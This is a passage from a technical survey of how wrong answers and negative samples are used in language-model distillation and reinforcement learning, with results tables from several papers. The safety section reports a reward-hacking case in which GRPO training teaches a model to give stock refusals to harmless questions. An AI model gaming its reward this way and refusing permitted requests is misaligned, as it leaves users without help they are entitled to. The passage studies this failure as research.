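| DeepSeek's own distilled 1.5B model | 83.2 | 28.3 | 62.1 | 26.0 | 43.1 | 48.6 |

DeepSeek trained its model on 800,000 examples, about six times as many as REDI used. Positive-only training had levelled off after about five passes, so repeating the correct traces probably doesn't explain REDI's gain of 3.7 points. With α = 1, REDI roughly matched carefully tuned DPO and SimPO. Xu and colleagues report that it beat both when failures had a lower weight.

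### One divergence for the teacher's answers, another for the student's

A distillation method can also use the student's own answers as negative samples. *DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without checking whether the answers are wrong. An earlier method put teacher and student answers into the DPO loss, with the teacher as the reference policy. Because the student's answers are unlikely under the teacher, their implicit rewards start far too high, and the loss sharply lowers their probability. With A as the teacher's answer, C as the student's and β = 1, DPO's weight starts at 0.91 instead of 0.5. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, the negative log-likelihood of student answers rose to 91 while that of teacher answers was still about 20, and the student wrote degenerate sentences.

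DistiLLM-2 instead uses a different divergence for each source, computed token by token:

- on the teacher's answers, KL( π_T ‖ απ_T + (1 − α)π )
- on the student's answers, KL( π ‖ (1 − α)π_T + απ )

The first is a forward KL, and minimising it raises the student's probability for tokens where it is much lower than the teacher's. The second is a reverse KL, which lowers the student's probability for tokens where it is much higher than the teacher's. Neither changes the student once the two models agree.

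Here α is a mixing weight, unrelated to the α in REDI. Mixing a little of the first distribution into the second keeps every log-ratio below log(1/α), or 2.3 when α = 0.1. In an ordinary reverse KL, a token with probability 0.5 under the student and 0.000001 under the teacher has a log-ratio of 13.1. This limit on the log-ratio prevents a few such tokens from dominating training.

Matching each divergence to its source was important. Earlier work by the same group had found no benefit from combining the two divergences on answers from a single source. Ko and colleagues also tried letting the teacher correct the student's answers in the second term during sampling, but students trained this way did worse than those trained on their own unedited answers. The best negatives were thus texts that the student was likely to write and the teacher was not. Replacing the teacher's answers with those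 of other, stronger models also hurt performance.

Across three teacher-student pairs, language-model judges preferred DistiLLM-2's answers to those of a fixed comparison model 58.7%, 56.5% and 74.8% of the time. The best earlier method for each pair scored 56.4%, 54.5% and 70.3%. In a separate test, using different losses for teacher and student answers raised the average win rate from 41.6% to 43.6%. Adjusting α for each example and gradually increasing the weight on student answers raised it to 46.5%, so using different losses accounts for less than half of the total gain.

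### Negative samples from a weaker model

As a student improves in on-policy distillation, its old mistakes disappear from its samples, so the teacher no longer corrects them. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, keep such mistakes in the data by sampling some or all of the answers from a weaker model, which they call the negative policy. This is usually a smaller model from the student's family, such as Qwen3-0.6B for a Qwen3-1.7B student. The reward for each token is still R, so a token gains probability if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, even if the weaker model wrote it.

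Hwang and colleagues argue that this pushes the student away from the weak model, because the weak model's tokens have a negative average reward. But the student's own tokens also have a negative average reward, equal to −KL(π ‖ π_T). If the weak model gave A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.30, its average reward would be −0.93, compared with −0.59 for the student.

When all the answers come from the weak model, each update is the gradient of −R²/2, where R is the log-ratio between teacher and student. Training then minimises the average of R² on the weak model's text instead of a reverse KL. If the student's logits are free and the weak model can produce every answer, the only minimum is still a student that matches the teacher. The weak model therefore affects which answers the correction concentrates on, but not the final target.

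This also makes fixed negative samples much safer than in plain REINFORCE. The penalty on a bad token shrinks to zero as the student's probability for it approaches the teacher's, and becomes a reward if the student's probability falls below the teacher's. Hwang and colleagues could therefore generate the weak model's answers in advance. This cut one student's training time from 9 hours 19 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, not counting the time to generate the answers.

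The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Student | Mode | Before | On-policy distillation | With the weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | non-thinking | 35.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | non-thinking | 46.8 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | non-thinking | 45.7 | 65.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | thinking | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
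| Qwen3-4B | thinking | 72.9 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking | 73.3 | 71.7 | 74.3 |

The gains are large with thinking mode off. With it on, ordinary distillation made all three students slightly worse at mathematics, and much of the gain from adding the weaker model's answers came from undoing that harm. Hwang and colleagues chose the share of weak-model answers for each row using the test scores, which somewhat inflates their method's reported gains.

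The best evidence comes from changing the source of the answers. For the 1.7B student, only the weaker model's answers gave better results than ordinary on-policy distillation, while answers from larger models, including the teacher, lowered accuracy. Degrading the student's own sampling helped less. The average score on four tests was 42.9 with ordinary sampling, 43.8 with a high temperature, 43.9 with a prompt telling the student to solve problems at an elementary-school level, and 46.3 with the weaker model's answers.

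The four-answer example doesn't reproduce this advantage. One step of size 1 raises the share of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.42 with the student's own samples and to 0.40 with the weak model's samples. The benefit in real models probably comes from long answers with flawed beginnings and from mistakes that would otherwise be missing from the data, neither of which the example includes.

### When the teacher's probabilities mislead

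On-policy distillation penalises any token to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does, even if the token is useful. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in which the teacher was a copy of the student that had been given a correct solution. Because it had the solution, the teacher gave low probability to words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", which the student uses when it reconsiders a step. Adding this teacher's reward to GRPO lowered Qwen3-8B's best average on five mathematics tests from 57.4 to 30.6.

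Shen and colleagues reversed the signal, so that training moved the student away from the informed teacher, and the average rose to 65.7. The reversed signal beat GRPO by 2.1 to 11.5 points on all five models they tried.

The choice of divergence matters more when the student is pushed away from the teacher, because a divergence has a minimum but may have no maximum. Reverse KL would give a bonus of 20 to a token that is e²⁰ times less likely under the teacher than under the student. Shen and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which caps the bonus at ½ log 2, or about 0.35, while the penalty on tokens more likely under the teacher can keep growing. They also switch the term off when the teacher's entropy is too low for the comparison to be informative.

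### Comparing repairs that worked with repairs that failed

*Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model's hints to help build a teacher from the strong model itself. The strong model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, starts a solution. The weak model, Gemma-3-4B, then writes 16 alternative hints of up to 16 tokens each, and the strong model continues from each one. A checker separates the hints that led to a correct answer from those that did not. If all 16 had the same outcome, the method discards that point in the solution.

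For each of the next few tokens, the method averages the strong model's predictions after the successful hints (p₊) and after the failed ones (p₋). The teacher is

q(v) ∝ p₀(v) · exp( η · [log p₊(v) − log p₋(v)] )

where p₀ is the original prediction without a hint and η = 2. Clipping keeps the difference in brackets between −4 and 4. This is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with the difference as the reward and β = 1/η, so the teacher stays close to the original prediction. The strong model then trains to match q without seeing any hint.

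For example, suppose the next word is either "add" or "multiply", and "add" has a probability of 0.30 originally, 0.50 after successful hints and 0.25 after failed ones. The teacher gives "add" a probability of 0.79, whereas copying the predictions that follow successful hints would give only 0.50.

The weight on each position depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p₊ and p₋. The weight is near zero where it made no difference to the next token whether the hints succeeded or failed. It reaches its maximum at a divergence of 0.002, out of a possible 0.69, so the weighting mainly removes positions with almost no contrast. Without this weighting, average accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.0%.

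The full Woodpecker method produced a small gain. Over 1,763 problems, accuracy was 53.4% before training, 53.8% after fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, and 54.8% with Woodpecker. Accuracy rose by 10 and 13 points on two AIME tests, which amounts to seven more problems solved out of 60. Two further runs, one with a different weak model, gave 54.7% and 54.6%, so the result is repeatable. There was no gain when the strong model wrote its own hints.

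When Wang and colleagues built the teacher from successful hints alone, accuracy collapsed to 22.1%. This shows that p₊ must be compared with something, but not that it must be compared with failures. If the variant dropped log p₋, it would reward every token that was already likely. Comparing p₊ with the original prediction p₀ would have been a fairer test of whether failures are needed.

### When a teacher's failures help

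Tiwari and colleagues tested which students benefit from a teacher's failed answers. They saved the answers that teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote during GRPO training and reused them for five students with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. For most students, DPO on correct and failed answers matched or beat fine-tuning on the correct ones. DPO failed for Gemma-2-2B with both teachers and did worse than fine-tuning for LFM2.5-1.2B with the larger teacher. These two students gave the lowest likelihood to the teacher's correct answers.

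Fine-tuning first on problems the teacher always solved helped the weak cases. With the smaller teacher, it raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH-500 score after DPO from 4.3% to 17.1%. For the three students that already assigned high probability to the teacher's answers, it changed the score by at most three points in either direction. REDI also begins with fine-tuning on correct traces, and this result suggests that its first stage does more than set a baseline.

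For the DPO stage, Tiwari and colleagues paired the correct and failed answers to which the teacher had assigned the highest likelihood per token when writing them. Students tended to rank the answers much as the teacher did, so this method favours failures that the student might produce. Students trained on these pairs scored 1.7 points higher on average than those trained on random pairs, although the method changed the correct answers as well as the failed ones. The full recipe scored 0.4 points below the standard procedure in mathematics and 0.9 above it in coding, without any new answers from the teacher. Each result comes from a single training run.

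Failed teacher traces that the student is unlikely to produce make poor negatives. Penalising them mostly raises the probability of the student's most likely answer, which may itself be wrong (the squeezing effect), and teaches the student little about its own errors. A failed trace is useful as a negative when the student could have made the same mistake and already assigns a reasonably high probability to the correct alternative. Imitating a trace that is very different from the student's own output may still help a base model that has not yet learned to reason at length.

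## Experiments on reasoning: positives only, negatives only, or both

Many of the comparisons so far changed both the loss and the data, so they don't show how much of a gain came from the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, then trained one copy of a model on only the correct answers, another on only the wrong answers, and two more on both, one with PPO and one with GRPO.

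### One reward, split in two

The training set was the 7,500 training problems of MATH. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. For the tests, Zhu and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If c of n sampled answers are correct, they estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and AMC 2023, another American competition, has 40.

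| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positives only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negatives only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
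| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On a single try, the model trained only on its mistakes did almost as well on MATH as the one trained with GRPO. It helps explain this that the positives-only and negatives-only updates point in the same direction on average. It is harder to explain why the positives-only model fell behind the untrained one from four tries onwards. After 256 tries, it had still not solved 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for both the untrained model and the negatives-only one. The difference is about 285 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH.

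Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly with positives only, stayed close to the untrained model's with negatives only, and was in between with PPO and GRPO. The positives-only run gained accuracy fastest at first, then levelled off while the others overtook it.

Weighted REINFORCE trains on both correct and wrong answers but gives correct ones a reward of only 0.1. In the four-answer example, the average reward is then −0.67, and subtracting it leaves weights of +0.77 for correct answers and −0.33 for wrong ones. These are 1.1 times the weights that rewards of 1 and 0 would give, so the average update still has the usual direction, but the wrong answers in a batch contribute most of the update. This version matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH and kept nearly all of the untrained model's pass@256. Its lead on AIME is only two problems, with 17 solved (56.7%) against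 GRPO's 15 (50.0%). A better reason to prefer it to training on negatives alone is that its performance did not decline in long runs.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off, to see which training would bring out ability that the model doesn't show in this mode. Positives-only training failed to do so and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC. Negatives-only training reached a pass@1 of 94.0 on MATH, and GRPO, which uses both positives and negatives, reached 93.9. Both are close to the 94.5 the model scores with thinking on. In this setting, including wrong answers in training helped a great deal, but leaving out the correct ones brought no further benefit.

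### The Llama result

The first version of Zhu and colleagues' paper tested only Qwen models. The final version, published at NeurIPS 2025, adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and according to its abstract, negatives-only training is consistently better than no training at every k up to 256. But according to a summary of the paper on Papernotes, every reinforcement method made Llama worse, and negatives-only training did the least damage. Because the summary conflicts with the abstract and has no figures for Llama, the direction and size of the effect on Llama are uncertain.

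A dependence on the base model would make sense, because a penalty moves probability towards the other answers that are already likely. Suppose two models both give the wrong answer C a probability of 0.5. The first gives the correct answers, A and B, a combined probability of 0.45 and another wrong answer, D, 0.05. The second gives A and B a combined 0.05 and D 0.45. One step of size 1 against C raises the combined probability of A and B from 0.45 to 0.62 in the first model. In the second, it stays at about 0.05, while D rises from 0.45 to 0.67. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* also found that negatives-only training helped only certain models.

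Llama models can improve through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as those from a checker. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the pass@1 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 23.4 to 31.1 on AMC 2023 and from 6.9 to 15.7 on AIME 2024. However, training lowered the scores at the largest number of tries, from 100 to 87.5 on AMC and from 50 to 40 on AIME.

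### A strong positives-only baseline

Xiong and colleagues found much less need to train on wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, with four answers per problem. They tuned each method separately. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with 16 answers per problem.

| Training | Kinds of answer used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
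|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| DPO, repeated on new samples | both | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | both | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | both | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ is RAFT with two additions from PPO: the probability ratio, which corrects for answers sampled from a slightly older policy, and the clip. The clip is needed, because the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT. Together, the additions closed nearly all of the four-point gap between RAFT and GRPO on Qwen and about two-thirds of the gap on Llama. Someone comparing only plain RAFT with GRPO would have thought the improvement came from training on wrong answers, when it came mostly from better handling of correct ones.

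REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, did worse than RAFT++ on both models, although it trained on more of the data. To find out why GRPO did better than REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues changed one thing at a time on the Llama model and tracked the reward during training. Removing the prompts on which all four answers were wrong gave the largest gain, while removing those with only correct answers did little. Removing both kinds kept entropy steadier and raised the reward slightly further. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They called the version that removes both kinds of prompts Reinforce-Rej. It matches GRPO's accuracy and stays closer to the initial policy.

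The all-wrong prompts probably do harm because their updates are mostly noise. If the model answers a prompt with C with probability 0.60, D with 0.38 and the correct A with 0.02, rewards of 0 and −1 lower C's logit by only 0.012 per step on average. But the number of Cs in a batch of four varies by chance, which shifts C's logit by about 0.25 in either direction. GRPO avoids this noise by skipping all-wrong groups.

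One result doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting each group's mean reward also cancels the update for an all-wrong group, yet the version of REINFORCE that did only this gained no reward and drifted further from the initial policy. Mean subtraction also changes the weights in mixed groups. With one correct answer in four, the correct answer's weight goes from 1 to 1.5 and each wrong answer's from −1 to −0.5. Dropping the all-wrong prompts helped REINFORCE, but the ablation doesn't show that this explains all of GRPO's advantage.

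### Getting a signal from all-wrong groups

Much of GRPO's compute goes to groups with no correct answer. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even with 16 answers per problem, nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. Their method, LENS, uses these groups by penalising a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it.

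The derivation treats the policy as a reward model. Let δ be 1 divided by the number of correct answers. A policy that divides its probability equally among the correct answers gives each of them a probability of δ, so π(y)/δ can serve as an estimate of the chance that y is correct. Fitting this estimate to the checker's verdicts by maximum likelihood leads to a policy gradient with these rewards:

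- for a correct answer, 1
- for a wrong answer, −π(y) / (δ − π(y))

In the four-answer example, two answers are correct, so δ is 0.5. The wrong answer D, at 0.20, gets a reward of −0.67, and at 0.05 it would get −0.11. C, at 0.50, gets an infinite penalty because its estimated probability of being correct is 1.

Feng and colleagues moderate this formula before using it. They replace the probability of the whole answer with the average probability per token (a geometric mean), because otherwise length would determine the penalties. When every answer in a group is wrong, they set δ to twice the highest of these averages, which caps the penalty at 1. They then divide the penalties by the group size, subtract the group's mean and multiply the result by 0.25.

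Suppose half of the 16 wrong answers have an average token probability of 0.90 and the other half 0.80. The first half gets a weight of −0.0016 and the second +0.0016. In a GRPO group with equally many correct and wrong answers, the weights are +1 and −1, more than 600 times as large. The update also moves probability from the wrong answers the model was more confident in to those it was less confident in, instead of making all of them less likely. This slightly encourages the model to try something else.

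The two findings can both hold because they compare no update with different alternatives. Xiong and colleagues found that no update was better than a full penalty on every answer in an all-wrong group. Feng and colleagues found that a very small update, with weights that sum to zero, was better than no update. The groups differ too. In the four-answer example, going from four samples to 16 cuts the chance of an all-wrong group from 24% to 0.3%, so an all-wrong group of 16 almost always comes from a hard problem.

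| Model and training problems | GRPO, pass@1 | LENS, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@16 | LENS, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH and DAPO | 54.1 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH and DAPO | 67.1 | 68.6 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH and Numina | 56.9 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH and Numina | 65.9 | 68.5 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

All scores are on the MATH test set, and the first two rows average two runs each. The gains were largest on the harder problems, where all-wrong groups are most common. LENS also changes the penalties in mixed groups, so the researchers tested the two changes separately in the third setting. Changing only the all-wrong groups gave a score of 58.1, and changing only the mixed groups gave one of 57.4.

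LENS outperformed GRPO in all four settings, which is fairly good evidence that it is an improvement. There is weaker evidence that the all-wrong groups are responsible, because it consists of a 1.3-point gain in one run, and Chaudhry's GRPO scores often varied by more than that between random seeds. The gain is also surprisingly large given how small the weights are according to the published formulas. For the Llama model, changing the training problems moved GRPO's pass@16 by ten points, four times as much as switching to LENS did.

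### Why the range of solutions narrows

A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so nothing in the objective protects the rarer ones. Lochab and colleagues found in 2026 that the more likely of two correct answers appears in more batches, which widens its lead. In the four-answer example, if training follows the average update in very small steps, A goes from twice as likely as B to five times as likely when the policy is 79% correct, and to eight times as likely at 90%. At that point B's probability is still about 0.10, the same as at the start, so the whole gain has gone to A.

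Positives-only and negatives-only training have the same average update, so this calculation gives the same result for both. Training on wrong answers therefore can't fix this part of the narrowing.

GRPO and negatives-only training help avoid overtraining on problems the model has already solved, because they make no update when every sample in a group is correct. Positives-only training still updates the model on these groups. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.60 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.10 to C, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. All eight samples in a group will be correct 43% of the time. If six are A and two are B, one positives-only step of size 1 raises A to 0.65 and lowers B to 0.27, only because A came up a little more often than expected. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of fully solved prompts was highest in the positives-only run, so these updates also become more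 frequent as training goes on.

Loosening the clip can also slow the fall in entropy, without training on wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues tried RAFT++ on the Llama model with an upper clip of 0.28 instead of 0.2, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability before they are clipped. Entropy stabilised, and the model earned more reward late in training than with the ordinary clip. Reinforce-Rej addresses the problem more directly by dropping the solved groups.

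Whether training on both right and wrong answers preserves the model's range of answers depends on the balance between them. GRPO penalises wrong answers at every step but still narrows the policy. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models with up to 1,024 tries per problem. Beyond 256 tries, GRPO did worse than the untrained model for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. The paper's own variant, designed to encourage exploration, stayed ahead of the untrained model for those three but not for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, possibly because the best policy lay too far from where training started.

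Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, attribute the loss of diversity to excessive reward for correct answers, but they warn that heavier penalties may also suppress content that wrong answers share with correct ones. This risk is consistent with the displacement Deng and colleagues saw in GRPO. ResRL is designed to separate the shared content from the rest before applying the penalty.

On this evidence, negative samples slow the narrowing but do not stop it. The strongest evidence that they could stop it is the negatives-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lost nothing on MATH up to 256 tries. But that is one model, and negatives-only runs deteriorated when they continued for hundreds of updates.

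### How far the results can be compared

Zhu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues mostly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the first study, positives-only training achieved 83% of GRPO's gain on a single try at MATH. In the second, RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 95% on Llama, averaged over the three tests. The large losses in the first study appear only with many tries, and the second study did not report results for many tries. Pass@256 matters little to a developer who will show users one answer, but it matters more when a program can test many attempts and keep one that works, or when further training depends on finding rare solutions.

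Both studies began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but before training Zhu and colleagues measured 63.2% on MATH, while Xiong and colleagues measured 41.3% on a 500-problem selection from it. The first group sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and the second at 1.0, with a different prompt. GRPO therefore appears to add 13 points in one study and 40 in the other. Some of the 40 probably comes from training the model to concentrate on its most likely answers, which lowering the temperature does without training. This would inflate the measured gains of every method that reduces entropy, and those of positives-only training the most.

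The one-sided runs also trained on unequal amounts of data. Each round produced 8,192 answers. If training accuracy was similar to test accuracy, the positives-only run used about 5,200 of them at first, and the negatives-only run used about 3,000, falling to 2,000 as the model improved. A policy that trains on fewer answers may keep more of its diversity because it has changed less. This can't be the full explanation, since the positives-only model ended with lower accuracy on MATH as well as lower diversity. Comparing the runs at equal distance from the initial policy would have been a fairer test.

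Pass@k can mislead when k is large. With 256 samples per problem, pass@256 involves no averaging, so one lucky sample counts as a solved problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 different guesses would cover about a quarter of them. A model that makes many different guesses can score well without finding a valid solution, which favours the untrained model and any method that keeps entropy high. Pass@k also doesn't measure how many different methods a model can use for a problem it solves. Xiong and colleagues left out AIME 2024 because its 30 problems gave noisy trends for every algorithm.

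Most of these experiments use Qwen models, which have strong mathematical knowledge, and penalties should work best on such models. Chen and colleagues ran each of their 7B experiments three or four times, so NFT's lead over positives-only training at that size does not depend on a single run. However, they used a plain positives-only baseline, and RAFT++ shows how much such a baseline can improve without any wrong answers.

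## Experiments on preferences and safety

Preference and safety training have no checker to rely on, so their results depend heavily on who or what judges the answers.

### When negative gradients helped

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separated two features that many methods combine: sampling new answers from the current policy and lowering the probability of rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers in a fixed dataset has neither feature. RAFT has only the first, DPO only the second, and PPO both.

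Artificial tasks made it possible to control how likely the reference policy was to give the best answers. In one task, the preference data favoured short answers, which the reference policy seldom gave. DPO did much better here than fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and PPO learned faster when its samples were fresher. In another task, the best answers were of average length, which the reference policy already tended to write, and all the methods did about equally well. On realistic preference data, DPO raised the score from a separate reward model much more than fine-tuning did. Training on negative samples also worked well together with fresh sampling. When the reference policy was unlikely to give the best answers, DPO on freshly sampled pairs beat both ordinary DPO and PPO.

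Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits by speed. In theory all these methods could reach the same policy, but real training stops early. Fresh samples and negative gradients make training behave like reverse KL, which moves probability quickly onto a few good answers, while fine-tuning on fixed answers minimises forward KL. With free logits, policy p and target q, a step of size η changes the logit of answer y by:

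- forward KL: η( q(y) − p(y) )
- reverse KL: η · p(y) · [ log( q(y)/p(y) ) + KL(p ‖ q) ]

A forward-KL step never changes a logit by more than η, but a reverse-KL step has no such limit. In the four-answer example, with the β = 0.1 optimum as the target, the first step raises A's logit by 1.40η under reverse KL and 0.47η under forward KL. All four logit changes are three times as large under reverse KL, so forward KL would take the same first step with three times the learning rate. When good answers have unequal rewards, the changes are no longer proportional. If two answers are equally far below their targets, reverse KL raises the logit of the more likely one by more.

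Later experiments narrowed these conclusions. In mathematics, Xiong and colleagues found that positive-only training on fresh samples scored within a point of GRPO. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, kept a fixed set of good preferred answers and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy. This form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed model and adjusts for length. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone scored 35.8, and the untrained model scored 12.7. The two methods scored similarly because this set-up rejects everything the policy writes, good or bad, and the average of ∇ log π over a policy's own samples is zero. With a small β, DPO's weight stays close to 0.5, so the penalties on rejected answers nearly cancel and leave ordinary fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty.

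Fresh samples helped more in another of their tests. When the policy's own answers served as the rejected ones in 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good preferred answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Tajwar and colleagues had not examined the quality of the reward model that scores fresh samples. In safety training, the reward model's quality can make fresh samples worse than recorded pairs.

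### Safety training with a learned reward

For the safety experiment in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The data were compliance–refusal pairs, with the refusal preferred for harmful prompts and the compliant reply for harmless ones. Some methods trained directly on these pairs. GRPO and f-GRPO instead sampled new replies and scored them with a reward model, which other researchers had trained on earlier preference data. The hybrid loss, f-HAL, combines the two:

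L = λ · (divergence loss on the recorded pairs) + (1 − λ) · (f-GRPO loss on new samples)

Setting λ to 1 or 0 gives one of the two parts alone, and the hybrid runs used ½.

The robustness score averages four measures: the distance between the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts, the share of attacks that fail on each of two sets of prompts designed to get around refusals, and accuracy in recognising toxic text. The utility score averages scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The total score is the mean of robustness and utility.

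| Method | Learns from | Attacks that succeed, 7B (two sets) | Utility, 7B | Total, 7B | Total, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | reward model | 62%, 67% | 44.3 | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO, Pearson | reward model | 2%, 17% | 43.5 | 54.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | pairs | 37%, 79% | 47.9 | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| KTO | pairs | 21%, 68% | 48.6 | 47.4 | 35.0 |
| BCO | pairs | 14%, 45% | 48.2 | 53.6 | 44.3 |
| Pearson | pairs | 0%, 16% | 48.2 | 66.1 | 46.9 |
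| Reverse KL | pairs | 1%, 9% | 47.1 | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| Hybrid, reverse KL | both | 0%, 5% | 46.6 | 66.3 | 55.4 |

Haldar and colleagues attribute GRPO's poor result to reward hacking, in which a policy raises the reward model's score without behaving better. In their example, the smaller GRPO model refuses to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, while a hybrid model answers normally. This probably happens because the reward model gives a stock refusal a moderate score on any prompt, while a base model's attempts to help vary widely in quality. GRPO reinforces the refusal whenever it scores above the group's average. Once every sample in a group is the same refusal, the rewards no longer move the model away from refusing.

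A small error in the reward can make the best policy refuse harmless questions. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to D, a stock refusal of a harmless question, 1 to A and B, and 0 to C. With β = 0.1, the best policy refuses 83% of the time. The recorded pairs counteract this because, for harmless prompts, the refusal is always the rejected reply. The half of the hybrid loss that uses these pairs therefore keeps lowering the refusal's probability, whatever score the reward model gives it.

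GRPO's refusals also gave little protection, since most attacks on the 7B model succeeded. The distance between safe and harmful prompts rose from 2.5 before training to only 4.6 with GRPO, and to 16.7 with the hybrid reverse KL. A model that refuses whatever the request has learned little about which requests are harmful, which may be why the altered prompts succeeded. The distance makes up a quarter of the robustness score, although it measures the model's internal state rather than its behaviour. The average of the other three measures still ranks the hybrid reverse KL first in the table and GRPO last.

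The best divergence changed with model size. Pearson nearly tied for first at 7B. At 1.5B, reverse KL led the six divergences trained on pairs alone, and Pearson came fourth. Adding new samples improved the total for four of the six divergences at 7B. At 1.5B it improved only two, each by less than a point. Haldar and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of exploration. Each method has only one score, so differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

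The form of a loss can matter as much as its divergence. KTO and the general total-variation loss both correspond to total variation, but at 7B KTO scored 47.4 and the general loss scored 58.5. The general KL loss had the lowest total of the six at both sizes, 51.2 and 40.7. This result is not evidence of how well KLDO performs, because KLDO handles its second average differently.

### Ranked answers

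Haldar and colleagues tested f-RPO, their method for ranked lists, on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A reward model ranked five answers to each of 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers kept the 2,279 prompts for which neighbouring answers differed by at least half a point.

They measured order by the correlation between this ranking and the trained model's own, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They measured quality by having GPT-4.1 mini compare each trained model's replies to 805 instructions with the same model's replies before training. One baseline, PL-DPO, extends DPO to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer. The other, Mallows-RCPO, uses a model based on distances between rankings.

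| Method | Order, Qwen 1.5B | Order, Qwen 7B | Win rate, Qwen 1.5B | Win rate, Gemma 2B | Win rate, Llama 3B | Win rate, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.44 | – | – | – | – |
| PL-DPO | 0.05 | 0.45 | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.04 | 0.47 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.15 | 0.48 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.13 | 0.49 | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

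Total variation had the highest win rate on three of the four models and reverse KL on the fourth. When all six divergences were compared on the smallest Qwen model, reverse KL ranked first and total variation second, at 0.149.

At 7B, total variation improved the overall order of the answers, but it ranked the best answer first for 28.4% of prompts, slightly below the untrained model's 29.3%. PL-DPO reached 30.5%. The improvement from total variation must therefore have come from lower in the lists, where recognising the weakest generator's style would help.

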